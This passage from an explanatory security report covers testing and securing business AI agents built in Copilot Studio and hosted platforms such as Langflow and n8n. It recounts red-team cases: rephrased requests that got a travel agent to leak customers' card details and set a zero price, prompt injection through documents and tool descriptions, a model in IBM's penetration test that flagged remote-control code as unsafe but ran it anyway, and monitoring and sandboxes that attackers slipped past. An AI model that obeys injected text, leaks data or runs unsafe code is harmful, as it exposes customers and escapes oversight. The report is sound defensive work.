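She could find the price problem without talking to the agent, by opening the settings of "update item" and reading which fields it can change. To find the identity problem, she has to try something a well-behaved customer wouldn't, such as asking for a stranger's booking. Many makers won't think of this. They built the agent to help people, so they test whether it does. Microsoft describes how a maker's confidence grows after a few test prompts and some promising answers.

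### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of conversations, and that n independent tests turn up no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Any failure rate above the bound would have produced a run with no failures less than 5% of the time.

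| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 15% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The shortcut slightly overstates the upper bound when there are few tests. The exact bound is 13.9% for 20 tests and 25.9% for 10. Because these are upper bounds, an agent that passes 20 tests may well fail much less than 15% of the time. But 20 tests will often miss rare failures. An agent that fails once in 100 conversations has an 82% chance of passing all 20, and would then fail about 100 times in its first 10,000 conversations.

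The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conversations the agent will have once it is live. Twenty chats with one maker, all in her own phrasing and about her own test booking, are less informative than 20 chats with randomly chosen customers.

Attackers break the assumption much more thoroughly, because they choose what to type. Even if only one phrasing in 100,000 makes the agent ignore its identity rule, and no ordinary customer would use it, an attacker who finds it can use it in every conversation and share it with others. On a small scale, Tenable's researchers also searched for a phrasing that would work. When the agent declined to list its actions, they reworded the request and tried again.

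An attacker can succeed just by trying repeatedly, even if he learns nothing from his failures. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give him a 95% chance of at least one success. The 300 clean tests that reassured the maker therefore don't show that the agent is safe from someone willing to make 300 attempts, which software can automate. Counting the conversations in which the agent fails also understates the harm, since Tenable obtained three customers' card details in a single message.

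More tests of the same kind would not solve this. The maker also needs different kinds of test.

### A test plan for the travel agent

It helps to write down what counts as a pass before running a test. In *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, alokrm recommends five entries for each test: the starting facts, the required outcome, the variation allowed, the behaviour forbidden and the evidence needed to decide. For a change of date, the starting facts might be that the customer has signed in and that booking 24 is hers. The required outcome is the new date in the list. The agent may word its reply however it likes and look things up in any order, but it must not alter any other field or booking. The evidence is a copy of the list from before and after the test, not the agent's own claim that it changed the date.

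**Normal cases** come first, because an agent that refused everyone would pass every security test. They should include awkward but legitimate requests. A customer with two trips may reasonably ask for both at once, so the tests should check that customers see only their own bookings, without limiting them to one at a time.

The maker's test should include requests that break each rule in the agent's instructions. The maker could ask for a stranger's booking, give the wrong name when the agent asks for identification, request a range of booking numbers, and ask for a lower price. Each request should be tried in several phrasings, since Tenable's agent declined one phrasing and accepted the next.

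Software can suggest some of these tests. *Generating Evals with WIQD* (Levert, 2026) demonstrates a Microsoft developer tool that reads an agent's manifest, the file listing its instructions, data and actions, and proposes tests from it. The example is a personnel assistant that must not discuss pay and must ask for confirmation before opening a support ticket. Levert argues that most such agents lack tests because it is hard to start from a blank page, not because their makers are lazy. But if the manifest has no rule about prices, the maker may have to notice the gap herself when she reviews the suggestions.

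**Hostile content in documents** needs its own tests because the attacker may never talk to the agent. In Zenity's test, the hostile text arrived by email. At a travel company, it could be in booking notes or a hotel's brochure. The maker can add a harmless instruction to a test document, such as to end the reply with a particular word. If the word appears, she should assume that more damaging text would work too. She learns little if the word doesn't appear, because an attacker will try other wordings.

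Tool descriptions from outside suppliers can also contain hostile text. Microsoft describes an attack of this kind in which each action looks normal and the default settings may raise no alert. Watching for unusual actions would not reliably catch it, so a change to an outside tool's description is a good reason to test again.

Tests of write actions should run on a copy of the data. Gilboa (2026) explains in *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available* that automated evaluations use the same tools and connectors as production. Microsoft presents this as an advantage because the results reflect how the agent really behaves, but a test that asks for a free trip could give a real customer one. The maker should connect the agent to a duplicate list with invented customers, run the tests, and compare the list before and after. When she reconnects the agent to the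 real list, she should check the permissions again, because they may differ from the copy's.

A builder needs to rerun tests after any change to the model, instructions or connectors. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes a feature that Microsoft was previewing in late 2026, which moves an agent to a newer harness, the software that runs the model and gives it access to tools. The feature builds a second agent beside the first and copies the instructions and tools to it, but leaves out the knowledge sources, formulas and child agents (smaller agents to which the first one delegates work). A travel agent moved this way could still edit bookings but would no longer have its price list. Microsoft's own guidance treats the move as a redesign, which makers can easily forget because they start it by typing one sentence.

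Frequent reruns can also get expensive. Collab365's *Microsoft starts billing Copilot Studio agents on the GitHub harness* reports that on the newer harness, since renamed the Microsoft Copilot harness, customers pay for previews, tests and evaluations as well as live use. A small company might rerun only the tests for forbidden requests and actions that change data after every edit, and run the full set of tests after larger changes.

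### What Copilot Studio's evaluation functions measure

Agent Evaluation, which Microsoft released for general use on 31 March 2026, lets makers in Copilot Studio automate some of their testing. It runs a saved set of test questions and grades the results. Gilboa describes a quick option that generates 10 questions and a fuller one that generates up to 100. Each run leaves a record of the questions, the date, the user profile and every grade, so a manager can ask to see it before an agent goes live. Companies can also set the tests to run automatically whenever someone changes the agent.

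The release included a grader that checks whether the agent used the tools a test requires, according to a notice that itelio reposted. Makers can also define their own graders by specifying what the agent should do, what it must not do, and which outcomes count as a pass or a fail (Microsoft, *Custom graders in Copilot Studio*).

The main methods would have varied in how well they caught Tenable's two failures:

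| Method | What it measures | Would it have caught the failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, keywords, similarity, meaning | How closely the reply matches an expected answer | Only if a test asked for something forbidden and expected a refusal |
| General quality | How good the reply is | Probably not, since three complete bookings look like a helpful answer |
| Tool use | Whether the agent called the required tools | No, since "update item" is the right tool for a change of date and also changes prices |
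| Custom grader | Whether the reply meets a written standard | Yes for the card details, if the maker wrote the rule and a test that provoked the failure |

None of the methods Gilboa lists compares the bookings before and after a test, so the maker has to do this herself. Another weakness of expected answers, Jaloza (2026) argues in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, is that they cover only a limited part of what an agent may output. Jaloza recommends task-based criteria that subject experts refine over time.

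Later additions make failures easier to locate. According to another notice from itelio, makers have been able to evaluate a single agent step inside a workflow since June 2026. In August, Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) listed records of the agent's reasoning and support for larger test sets as still in development.

Microsoft acknowledges the main limitation in its documentation, which states that agent evaluation "measures correctness and performance, not AI ethics or safety problems". Microsoft tells customers to keep using separate safety reviews and content filters. In November 2026 it described graders for both safety and quality, but these are for Foundry, a separate platform.

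The generated questions have the same bias towards ordinary use. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* explains that the company judges them partly on whether a person would naturally ask them. That makes them a reasonable sample of what honest customers ask, so a hundred clean results might support the 3% bound for normal conversations. But those results would be almost no evidence of how the agent handles an attacker trying to get a free trip.

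The graders make mistakes too. To measure this, Microsoft's data scientists generate good replies, deliberately damage some of them, and count how often a grader flags the damaged ones and accepts the rest. Their article doesn't give the resulting rates. If a grader catches a share s of real failures, n tests with no flagged failures give an upper bound of about 3/(s × n) on the failure rate. With a grader that catches 80%, the bound after 300 such tests is 1.25%, or 125 failures in 10,000 conversations, compared with 100 for a grader that catches every failure. A maker can estimate s for her own grader by giving it replies she knows are bad, including one with a stranger's card number.

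## Ten common errors in Copilot Studio: whose access rights an agent uses

An agent can pass all its maker's tests even though its settings let the wrong people use it, or let it use the wrong person's access rights. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described ten such errors they had seen in organisations using Copilot Studio. They also published searches that administrators can run in Defender, Microsoft's security software, to find agents with each error.

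Microsoft says it sees these errors repeatedly, but it doesn't report how many agents it examined, what share had each error, or how often an error led to harm. The list is good evidence that all ten errors occur, but it doesn't show which is the most common. A company can find out how common each error is among its own agents by running the searches.

One of Microsoft's examples is a help desk agent built by someone in a support team. The maker connects it to a company database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. The maker also turns off the sign-in requirement, because only colleagues will use the agent and the data belongs to employees anyway. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten errors but doesn't list them. Two are the missing sign-in and the MCP tool. The use of the maker's credentials is probably a third, since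 without a sign-in the agent can't use each user's own access rights.

### The ten errors by cause

| Cause | Error | How it usually arises | What the search looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | The whole organisation can use the agent | Broad sharing is quick and often has no limit | Agents open to the organisation or to other organisations |
| Authentication | Users don't have to sign in | The maker turned sign-in off for a trial or thought it optional | Agents that require no authentication |
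| Credentials | The agent runs on its maker's access rights | The maker chose "Maker-provided credentials" for a tool | Published agents and MCP tools with that setting |
| Credentials | The agent's logic contains a password or key | The maker pasted it in while fixing a fault | Secrets in the agent's topics and actions |
| Risky actions | The agent sends raw web requests | The maker copied a sample request instead of using a connector | Unencrypted requests, unusual ports, and services that already have a connector |
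| Risky actions | The agent can email data out of the company | The maker let the model fill in the recipient, or allowed outside addresses | Emails with model-written inputs or external recipients |
| Risky actions | The agent has MCP tools that nobody reviews | The maker copied them from another agent or left them in after use | Any agent with an MCP tool |
| Risky actions | The model chooses tools without instructions | The maker left the instructions blank | Published agents of this kind with no instructions |
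| Missing owners | Agents, actions or connections lie unused | Nobody removed them | Published agents unused for 30 days, drafts unchanged for 30 days, and unused actions or connections |
| Missing owners | The agent has no active owner | The owner left the company | Agents whose owner has a disabled account |

Sharing controls which colleagues can open an agent, while authentication controls whether they have to sign in. If 5,000 employees can use an agent and all must sign in, the company at least knows who its users are. If the agent requires no sign-in, anyone with the link can use it, including people outside the company.

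Microsoft says some agents lack a sign-in requirement because their makers left the setting at its default, yet the same article says authentication is on by default. These agents may predate a change in the default. According to Microsoft's *Configure enterprise-level security for Copilot Studio*, the company changed the default so that all new agents require a sign-in, which implies that earlier ones did not. Makers can still turn the requirement off after a warning. Administrators can overrule them by requiring a sign-in for every agent interaction, an option that Microsoft (2025) introduced in preview.

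The risky actions are most dangerous when combined with prompt injection. If the model fills in the recipient of an email, a hostile message could cause the model to send internal data to a stranger. Makers can prevent this by fixing the recipient in advance. Raw web requests are also risky because they bypass the identity checks and company policies that apply to connectors. If the instructions are blank, the model has little to guide it except users' messages. Filling them in helps, but Tenable's experiment showed that instructions guarantee little.

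People can still call unused agents, and a connection that nobody has used for months may still have its maker's full rights. The search for missing owners looks only for disabled accounts, so it would find the refund agent if the customer-service manager left the shop, but not if she moved to another department and forgot about it.

A match in one of these searches isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that gives opening hours on a public website shouldn't require a sign-in, and many MCP tools are there for good reason. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to ask the agent's owner whether the setting is deliberate, but they can't do this when the fault is that the agent has no owner.

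### One payroll question under three sets of rights

Suppose a finance manager builds an agent that answers questions about orders. She can read the orders and payroll tables in the company's database, but a colleague in the warehouse can read only orders. The agent has a single tool, which reads whichever table the model names. The colleague asks the agent what the sales director earned in October.

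If the agent runs on maker credentials, the tool opens the database as the finance manager. The database allows the request because she is allowed to read payroll, so the colleague gets the figure unless the model happens to decline. The database log records the lookup of the sales director's pay under her name, so anyone who investigates later will suspect her first.

With end-user credentials, the tool opens the database as the colleague and the database refuses. The refusal appears in the log under his name.

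An administrator could instead give the agent its own account that can read orders and nothing else. The database again rejects the request, but now the log shows the agent's account. To find out who asked, an investigator has to match the time of the request with the agent's record of conversations.

| The agent runs with | The colleague can obtain | The manager can obtain | Name in the database log |
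|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's rights | Orders and payroll | Orders and payroll | The manager, whoever asked |
| The user's rights | Orders | Orders and payroll | Whoever asked |
| Its own identity, limited to orders | Orders | Orders | The agent |

An agent for order questions never needs payroll, but under end-user credentials it can read payroll whenever the manager uses it. A hostile instruction hidden in an order note could then get the agent to fetch salaries. The restricted identity prevents this for every user, but it gives everyone the same access, so a temporary worker with no right to see orders could read them by asking the agent. The company would still have to limit who can open the agent.

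A user can obtain only what the tools can reach and the account behind them is permitted to access, so restricting either the tools or the account helps. If the tool could read only the orders table, the colleague would get no payroll data even on the manager's credentials, although every log entry would still carry the manager's name.

Maker credentials are much riskier when an agent is shared broadly. Suppose four people in a company of 200 may see payroll. If one of them builds an agent that reads payroll with their own credentials and shares it with everyone, all 200 can reach payroll through the agent, even though the database permissions haven't changed.

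### Why makers use their own credentials

Makers often choose this setting for sensible reasons. Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum for help with an agent that would give colleagues answers from ServiceNow, a system that companies use for support requests. He wanted the agent to use his access rather than theirs because his was read-only, which was enough for the agent's purpose. A reply that he attributed to Microsoft's support staff was wrong, and he eventually learnt about maker-provided credentials from a co-worker.

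The safer setting sometimes fails. A blogger at It Ain't Boring had a working connection, but the agent kept prompting him to verify it. After several attempts he switched to maker credentials and "it just worked". A maker in that position has a strong incentive to keep using maker credentials.

Microsoft warns makers when they publish an agent. The notice, reproduced in Pentyala's (2025) tutorial on the setting, begins "Anyone you share with can use the original author's credentials". The tutorial nevertheless presents maker credentials as a secure way to let people work with a database. In its example, the agent uses Pentyala's access only to save registration forms that users fill in, which is fairly safe. The same notice would appear for the payroll agent, so it doesn't help a maker tell the two cases apart.

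Microsoft recommends using the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as looking up a weather forecast or a support team's phone number, and the user's credentials when only some people may see the data. This rule is reasonable, but it works only if the maker knows everything her account can reach through the tool.

Microsoft is also unclear about which setting is the default. In its account of the ten errors, it says that maker credentials are the default for certain tools, and then that tools use end-user credentials by default. Different tools may have different defaults. The default matters less than the fact that makers can choose either setting unless an administrator intervenes, according to Microsoft's documentation for administrators.

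Unattended agents are the hardest case because nobody is there to sign in when an event such as an incoming email starts them. Microsoft therefore tells makers that every action in an autonomous agent needs working maker authentication. It has been slow to provide an alternative. D365 Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* carries an announcement that triggers using each user's own credentials would reach general availability on 2 June 2025. Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* describes the feature as appearing again in the plans for 2026, and the public preview mentioned earlier was due more than a year after the original date.

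Even then, the feature suits only agents whose users have accounts with the company. An employee could let an agent use her access rights to react to emails in her inbox. A customer who emails the shop for a refund has no such account, so the refund agent would still need either a staff member's access or its own identity.

### What the safer settings cost

With end-user credentials, each user must sign in, and do so again whenever access expires. Every user also needs access to the underlying system, which Duffy was trying to avoid. Microsoft lists support for user sign-in to tools in Teams, SharePoint, custom websites and live chat, but not in mobile apps or on the demonstration website.

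Since 25 August 2026, according to itelio's copy of Microsoft's notice, administrators have been able to block maker credentials. The block is off by default. Microsoft warns that turning it on immediately switches every tool in every agent in the affected environment (a separately managed area for building and running agents) to end-user credentials. People who start new conversations have to sign in, and agents that run in the background fail. Blocking maker credentials at the refund shop would therefore also stop the refunds. It would be better to list the background agents first and move them to an environment without the block.

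In July 2026, Microsoft's roadmap included a more selective control. *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a feature that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on the makers' own credentials, with general release planned for September. Makers could still use their own access while building. Sharing seems a better point at which to apply the restriction, because the finance manager does no harm by asking her own agent about payroll she can already read.

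Giving the agent its own restricted access takes an administrator's time, whereas a maker can choose maker credentials with one click. In Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, the administrator has to create a user account for the agent, attach it to the agent's identity and assign security roles that determine which data it can reach. Somebody also has to work out which tables the agent needs, and do so again when its job changes. Microsoft began a public preview of these accounts in May 2026 and promised an audit log of everything the agent does with them (Microsoft, 2026).

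### The identities Microsoft now assigns

Microsoft has automated one part of that work. Copilot Studio now gives each new agent an Entra Agent ID, its own entry in Entra, the directory where Microsoft's customers keep their staff accounts. Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents* described this as an optional preview in March 2026. By 30 November, KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported that administrators could no longer opt out. Microsoft's pages gave conflicting dates for the change, May and July 2026, which KBY Technologies could not reconcile.

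Despite the name, an agent with an Agent ID usually doesn't act with its own rights. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* states that turning on Agent IDs doesn't change how an agent authenticates. Makers still add connections as before. The finance manager's agent could therefore have its own Agent ID and still open the payroll table with her credentials. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, it would need the separate user account and security roles to read Dataverse with its own rights.

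**Old agents** don't get an Agent ID automatically. Microsoft previously told customers to build a replacement by hand, reconnect everything, watch it for 10 to 14 days and then retire the original. It advised against doing this for heavily used agents, because the new identity would break links to Teams, websites and other workflows. KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft began a gradual self-service migration on 24 August 2026, which lets administrators move agents in small batches and reverse the move if it fails. Until a company has done this, the directory is likely to hold the least information about its oldest agents.

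Permissions become easier to see. When a maker publishes an agent, Copilot Studio attaches to its Agent ID a list of the connectors it can use. Each entry covers every operation the connector offers, unless the maker picked individual actions, in which case it covers only those. An administrator could spot that an agent meant to look up orders can also delete them, without opening the agent.

The list has no entries for custom connectors, MCP servers or tools that call a web service directly, which overlap with the risky actions among the ten errors. The help desk agent's database tool would be missing. The entries also describe operations rather than data, so "read a row" looks the same whether the row contains an order or a salary.

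Conditional Access, an Entra feature that allows or blocks access based on circumstances such as location or risk, can use these permissions. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, though, its rules applied to an agent's identity only when the agent ran in Teams. On other channels, administrators could see the permissions but not enforce rules on them. KBY Technologies adds that the feature needs extra licences and that a policy aimed at human users doesn't cover agents' user accounts. A small company may be able to see its agents' identities but unable to afford the licences to restrict them this way.

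Microsoft says that sign-in and audit **logs** can now attribute an action to a particular agent instead of a generic application. An agent acting through its identity appears in Entra's audit log as a service principal, the directory's term for a program's account. But an agent acting through its own user account appears as a user, according to Microsoft, so an investigator has to check the account's type to know that it isn't a person. Entra also records sign-ins in one table when the agent acts for a human and in another when it acts alone, according to a guide on DEV Community.

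These records would only partly answer the payroll question. If the agent used the manager's connection, the database would still log her name, regardless of what Entra recorded about the agent. Records of changes to the agent may also be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio did not produce some of the log entries that Microsoft's documentation listed for administrative changes. KBY Technologies recommends exporting the audit trail before deleting an agent, because deletion also removes the agent's identity.

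The new system does help with ownership and identity theft. Copilot Studio records an agent's owner as its sponsor, so administrators know whom to ask about it, although some existing agents have no sponsor. Nobody at the customer's company, including its administrators, can produce the tokens that prove an agent's identity. Microsoft also says that an attacker who obtained an identity could not use its connector permissions to call Outlook or other services directly, because the connector platform checks each call against the company's policies.

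### A named agent with too much access

Giving every agent its own identity is not enough, as the payroll example shows. Suppose an administrator in a hurry gives the agent's account the finance department's role, which covers both tables. The warehouse colleague can still ask about the sales director's pay and get the answer, just as he did when the agent used the manager's credentials. The separate identity only corrects the log, which now names the agent, so the manager is no longer under suspicion.

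Using an agent identity doesn't prevent this. Compass Security (2026) found that agent identities and their user accounts can receive group memberships, directory roles and several kinds of permission, much as staff accounts do. Microsoft blocks some of the most powerful roles, but less powerful ones can still give access to payroll.

Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, published in November 2026, warns that permissions suited to an agent's first job may become excessive as it gains capabilities and connections. Some agents may start with more access than they need. KBY Technologies reports that Copilot Studio now adds Work IQ, a Microsoft service, to every new agent by default, with write operations enabled if the company's policies allow them. A maker who wants an agent that only answers questions may have to remove these abilities.

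Giving an agent its own account increases the risk, because the agent can carry on for years with permissions that nobody remembers granting. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announces accounts for agents that belong to the organisation and outlast any one employee's role. KBY Technologies says such an agent can have a mailbox and appear in Teams. When a company disables a leaver's account, an agent that relies on it will often break, and someone has to look at it. With its own account, the refund agent would no longer depend on its maker's sign-in, but her departure would also no longer interrupt it and prompt someone to check it.

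Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that overly broad permissions can let an agent take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, even when it is "working as designed". Tenable's travel agent could have set the same zero price even under a properly registered identity with an active sponsor.

Giving an agent its own identity is still worthwhile, because an administrator can restrict its account without changing anyone else's. For example, the administrator can remove the agent's access to payroll while the finance manager keeps the access she needs for her job. But someone has to notice that the agent doesn't need that access. The most practical time to check is when a maker adds a connection or a tool, since that is when access grows. The maker can limit that growth by choosing individual actions instead of a whole connector. Administrators can also restrict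 the connectors and actions available in an environment, which limits what an agent can do there even if its own permissions later expand.

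## IBM's test of an agent-publishing platform: risks in the shared host

Restrictions on an agent's access are only as secure as the server it runs on, and on a hosted platform that server often runs other customers' agents too. In 2025, a team at IBM Research carried out a penetration test, an authorized attack meant to find weaknesses, on one such platform. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that an ordinary user could run any code on the provider's machines, with little to keep that code away from everything else there.

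IBM's researchers don't name the platform. It was a proprietary product that had gone through formal development and review, which makes the result more worrying. But the test covered only one platform, so it can't show how common such weaknesses are, and the provider may have fixed them since.

### From playground to public address

The platform began as a chat playground where users could try out a language model. The provider then added a library of predefined tools and a way to create new ones, so users could quickly build an agent, test it and publish it to their workspace. Each published agent got a randomly generated public address, which is hard to guess but does not identify the people who use it.

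Two of the tools could run code. A Python interpreter let the model write and run programs, and a tool builder let users add their own tools by describing the inputs and supplying Python code. The refund agent might use the interpreter to total a month's refunds and a custom tool to check a courier's tracking numbers.

The designers put few restrictions on this code because they saw the platform as a place for development. They assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production, but the platform let users publish straight from the playground without requiring any.

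Even conscientious users couldn't have done what the designers expected, because the missing safeguards belonged on the provider's server. Users could rewrite an agent's instructions or remove a tool, but they couldn't configure the server. The weak isolation also put users at risk while they were experimenting, before anyone had published an agent.

### What the team found on the server

The researchers took the role of a user with a legitimate account and wanted to know whether that user could get beyond her own agent to the machine it ran on. They ignored the possibility that someone might publish a deliberately harmful agent, since that would not be a flaw in the platform itself.

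Both code tools could run operating system commands. When the researchers asked for code that would let them control the server remotely, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A more cautious model would not have prevented the attack, because the tool builder also had a debugging page that ran a user's code directly, without the model.

The code ran in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from others on the same machine, but this container had access to sensitive resources on the host. Outbound traffic was unrestricted, so the container could send data anywhere on the internet. It also held security certificates and settings that referred to the provider's internal services, which could help an attacker extend an attack. Some files remained after a session ended and were present in later containers.

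Eykholt and colleagues say the surviving files could let one user read another's data, though they don't report finding any customer's files. For example, if the shop's manager uploads a list of refunds for her agent to total and the list stays on the server, another user's code might read it a week later, even though neither she nor her agent did anything wrong.

### Why the maker could not have known

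The builder shows a maker her instructions, her tools and a chat panel, but not the container the agent runs in. When the manager asks for the month's total, she can't tell from the answer whether the server deletes her list afterwards.

A maker could have checked Tenable's travel agent for flaws by reading the tool's settings or asking for a stranger's booking. To check the shared host that IBM tested, a maker would have had to attack the provider's server, which takes specialist skill and may be illegal without permission.

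Developers who write their own agents can check more, but they can't check the host either. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner that checks an agent's code and configuration files for problems such as exposed passwords or overly broad file access. It found 40 of 42 known weaknesses in a set of 22 samples and raised 6 false alarms. The same team built the scanner and the test set, so the scanner may do less well on other agents. It can flag a tool that runs unchecked code, but it can't inspect a provider's container, and a maker who has only filled in forms may have no files to scan. Her employer's best option is to ask the provider for the results of an independent penetration test.

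### Monitoring that trusted the agent

The provider's own monitoring also missed the problem. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed this test together with a test of an assistant that fixes bugs in code stored on GitHub. The developers had relied on existing cloud infrastructure, including its logging and monitoring, because it had already hosted other applications. The monitoring did not flag the malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses.

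Monitoring of this kind should raise an alarm when an unknown computer abroad tries to open an internal database, but the same request from an agent inside the provider's network looks like it came from the provider's own software. Unusual behaviour is also harder to recognise in an agent than in an ordinary application, which has a fixed set of functions. An agent may write new code for each request, and an outsider may have influenced that code.

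The review also found that developers did not always keep execution traces. Ordinary server logs might show that a program contacted an unfamiliar address at 14:05, but not whether the maker had written that code deliberately, a customer's message had contained a prompt injection, or the model had made a mistake. The provider would close an account in the first case, search for other agents that had read the same message in the second, and change a tool in the third. Without a trace, the provider may also be unable to tell whose data the agent had just read, and may have to warn every customer.

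The provider of this platform needs server logs as well as traces of the model's steps, because code run from the debugging page never involved the model. It should keep both outside the container so that the agent's code can't alter them. It also needs a way to act on them in time. Eykholt and colleagues found that developers rarely blocked an agent's actions as they happened, because doing so would hinder its performance.

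### Four controls and who can supply them

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every agent.

| Control | What it does | Who can supply it on a hosted platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Limits what the agent's code can reach, even if the code is hostile | Only the provider |
| Context-dependent access | Allows a tool call only for the right user, data and task | The provider enforces the rules; the maker or her employer has to choose them |
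| Input and output checks | Reject hostile text, invalid tool calls and replies that contain secrets | Both: general filters from the provider, limits for the particular job from the maker |
| Trace logging | Records what the agent read, decided and did | The provider records; the deployer also has to read the traces |

Sandboxing would have reduced these risks the most. The agent's code would run under an account with few rights and connect only to approved addresses. The container would hold no certificates or internal settings that the code didn't need. The provider would also have to clear the container's storage between sessions.

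An ordinary role gives an agent the same rights whatever prompted its request, so hostile text can direct the agent to do anything the role allows. Access rules that depend on context can reduce this risk. For example, a rule might let the refund agent read an order only while serving the customer who placed it. The provider has to enforce the rule with a check that the model can't skip, but only the shop can say which orders the agent needs.

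Checks on inputs and outputs are the least reliable of the four when they have to recognise an attack. In IBM's other test, the researchers got round the coding assistant's lists of permitted and forbidden commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. A fixed limit, such as the £50 cap on refunds, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

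### Langflow and the keys it stores

The servers behind visual agent builders usually hold credentials for many other systems, so an attacker who compromises one can do more damage. Langflow is an open-source visual agent builder, now developed by IBM, that many users run on their own servers. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, the official US record of one of Langflow's flaws, versions before 1.3.0 had a fault in a function that validates code, which let remote attackers run code on the server without logging in.

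NIST published the record on 7 April 2025. On 5 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it.

An attacker who controls the builder can use whatever the builder can use. IBM warns in its *Security Bulletin* on later flaws in Langflow's custom components that an attack could expose the "data and secrets available to that process". Those secrets may include database passwords and model providers' keys. Encrypting them gives limited protection, because the server has to decrypt them whenever an agent runs. Langflow also generated some encryption keys with a random number generator unsuited to the purpose, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on secret handling.

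Suppose a company has 20 agents with three credentials each, and that any one server has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. If all the agents share a server, the company has a 2% chance of losing all 60 credentials. If each has its own server and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%,

but each break-in costs only three credentials. The expected loss is the same in both cases, at 1.2 credentials a year. Sharing replaces frequent small losses with a rare large one, which may be much harder to survive.

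The 2% is unlikely to stay the same, though. A server with 60 credentials is a more attractive target, and every maker with an account already has some access to it. On the other hand, the risks to 20 servers running the same outdated software are not independent, since an attacker who can break into one can break into them all.

Attackers repeatedly targeted Langflow in 2026. CISA's list included six Langflow flaws by late August, according to *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) by CrowdSec, which sells attack detection. CrowdSec also saw 275 internet addresses try to exploit another flaw in under two weeks. That flaw exposed the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Attackers were exploiting yet another flaw by 1 September, according to Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026), and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further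 attempts in October.

Late that month IBM disclosed two more critical flaws that attackers could exploit without an account. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that they affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that the only fix was to install 1.13.0. Nobody had reported attacks using them by 3 November.

Other software that stores many keys has similar problems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers harvesting credentials through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to model providers. Researchers quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) call n8n, a tool for automating workflows and building agents, "a single point of failure". A single n8n server may connect to a company's shared files, customer database and payment processor.

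### One patch for everyone

A shared host also has an advantage. When the provider repairs it, the fix protects every customer at once, including those who have never heard of the flaw. Owners of separate servers each have to notice the warning and install the update.

n8n offers the same software as a cloud service and for customers to run on their own servers. The company says in its *Security Advisory* that it fixed a critical flaw on 18 November 2025 and upgraded all affected cloud customers automatically. Customers with their own servers had to install the update themselves, and n8n didn't tell them why it mattered until January, because it wanted to give them time to install it before attackers learnt of the flaw. By 12 January, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026), working attacks were publicly available, including one that combined this flaw with another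 to take over a server without a login.

In February 2026 n8n announced fixes for seven more flaws, five of them critical. Cloud customers again had nothing to do.

Langflow shows how long owners can wait for a fix when each must update separately. The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix a flaw that Tenable had reported in January 2026. CrowdSec dates the repaired version to 14 April, which would make the wait about three months. Owners had no fix to install until then, and those who didn't follow the news may have gone without one for much longer.

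Central patching depends on the provider choosing to do it. A member of n8n's staff told a customer that cloud users usually have to update their own instances, and that this flaw was an exception. A shared host can also expose its customers to one another. In *n8n Sandbox Escape*, Cohen (2026) describes how researchers at Pillar Security broke out of the sandbox that n8n uses for small pieces of code in workflows. Anyone who could create a workflow could do this. On a customer's own server, the researchers could decrypt every stored credential. On n8n's cloud, they could reach internal services, including one that manages secrets. Cohen warns that a malicious customer might have been able to reach other customers' data, although some of the cloud's other defences held.

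The company had a fix in place two days after the report and replaced its own secrets, but a day later the researchers found a way around the fix. A complete repair followed in January. According to Arghire in *Critical N8n Sandbox Escape Could Lead to Server Compromise*, both failures occurred because the sandbox looked for dangerous code written in certain ways, and the researchers wrote it differently.

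Installing a patch does not make a stolen credential safe again. The provider can replace its own secrets, but the shop has to change its password for the payment service. Cohen advises everyone who ran an affected version to replace all the credentials stored in it. Even so, a small shop is probably safer on a well-run central host, because it is unlikely to watch for security notices over Christmas. A large company with its own security staff has more to gain from separate servers, if it keeps them all up to date.

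### How far ready-made protection can go

Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply "plug-and-play" protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple command. They conclude that giving developers more instructions to build securely won't solve the problem. Developers often rely on vague prompts to make the model handle security, or leave it to users who can't judge the risks.

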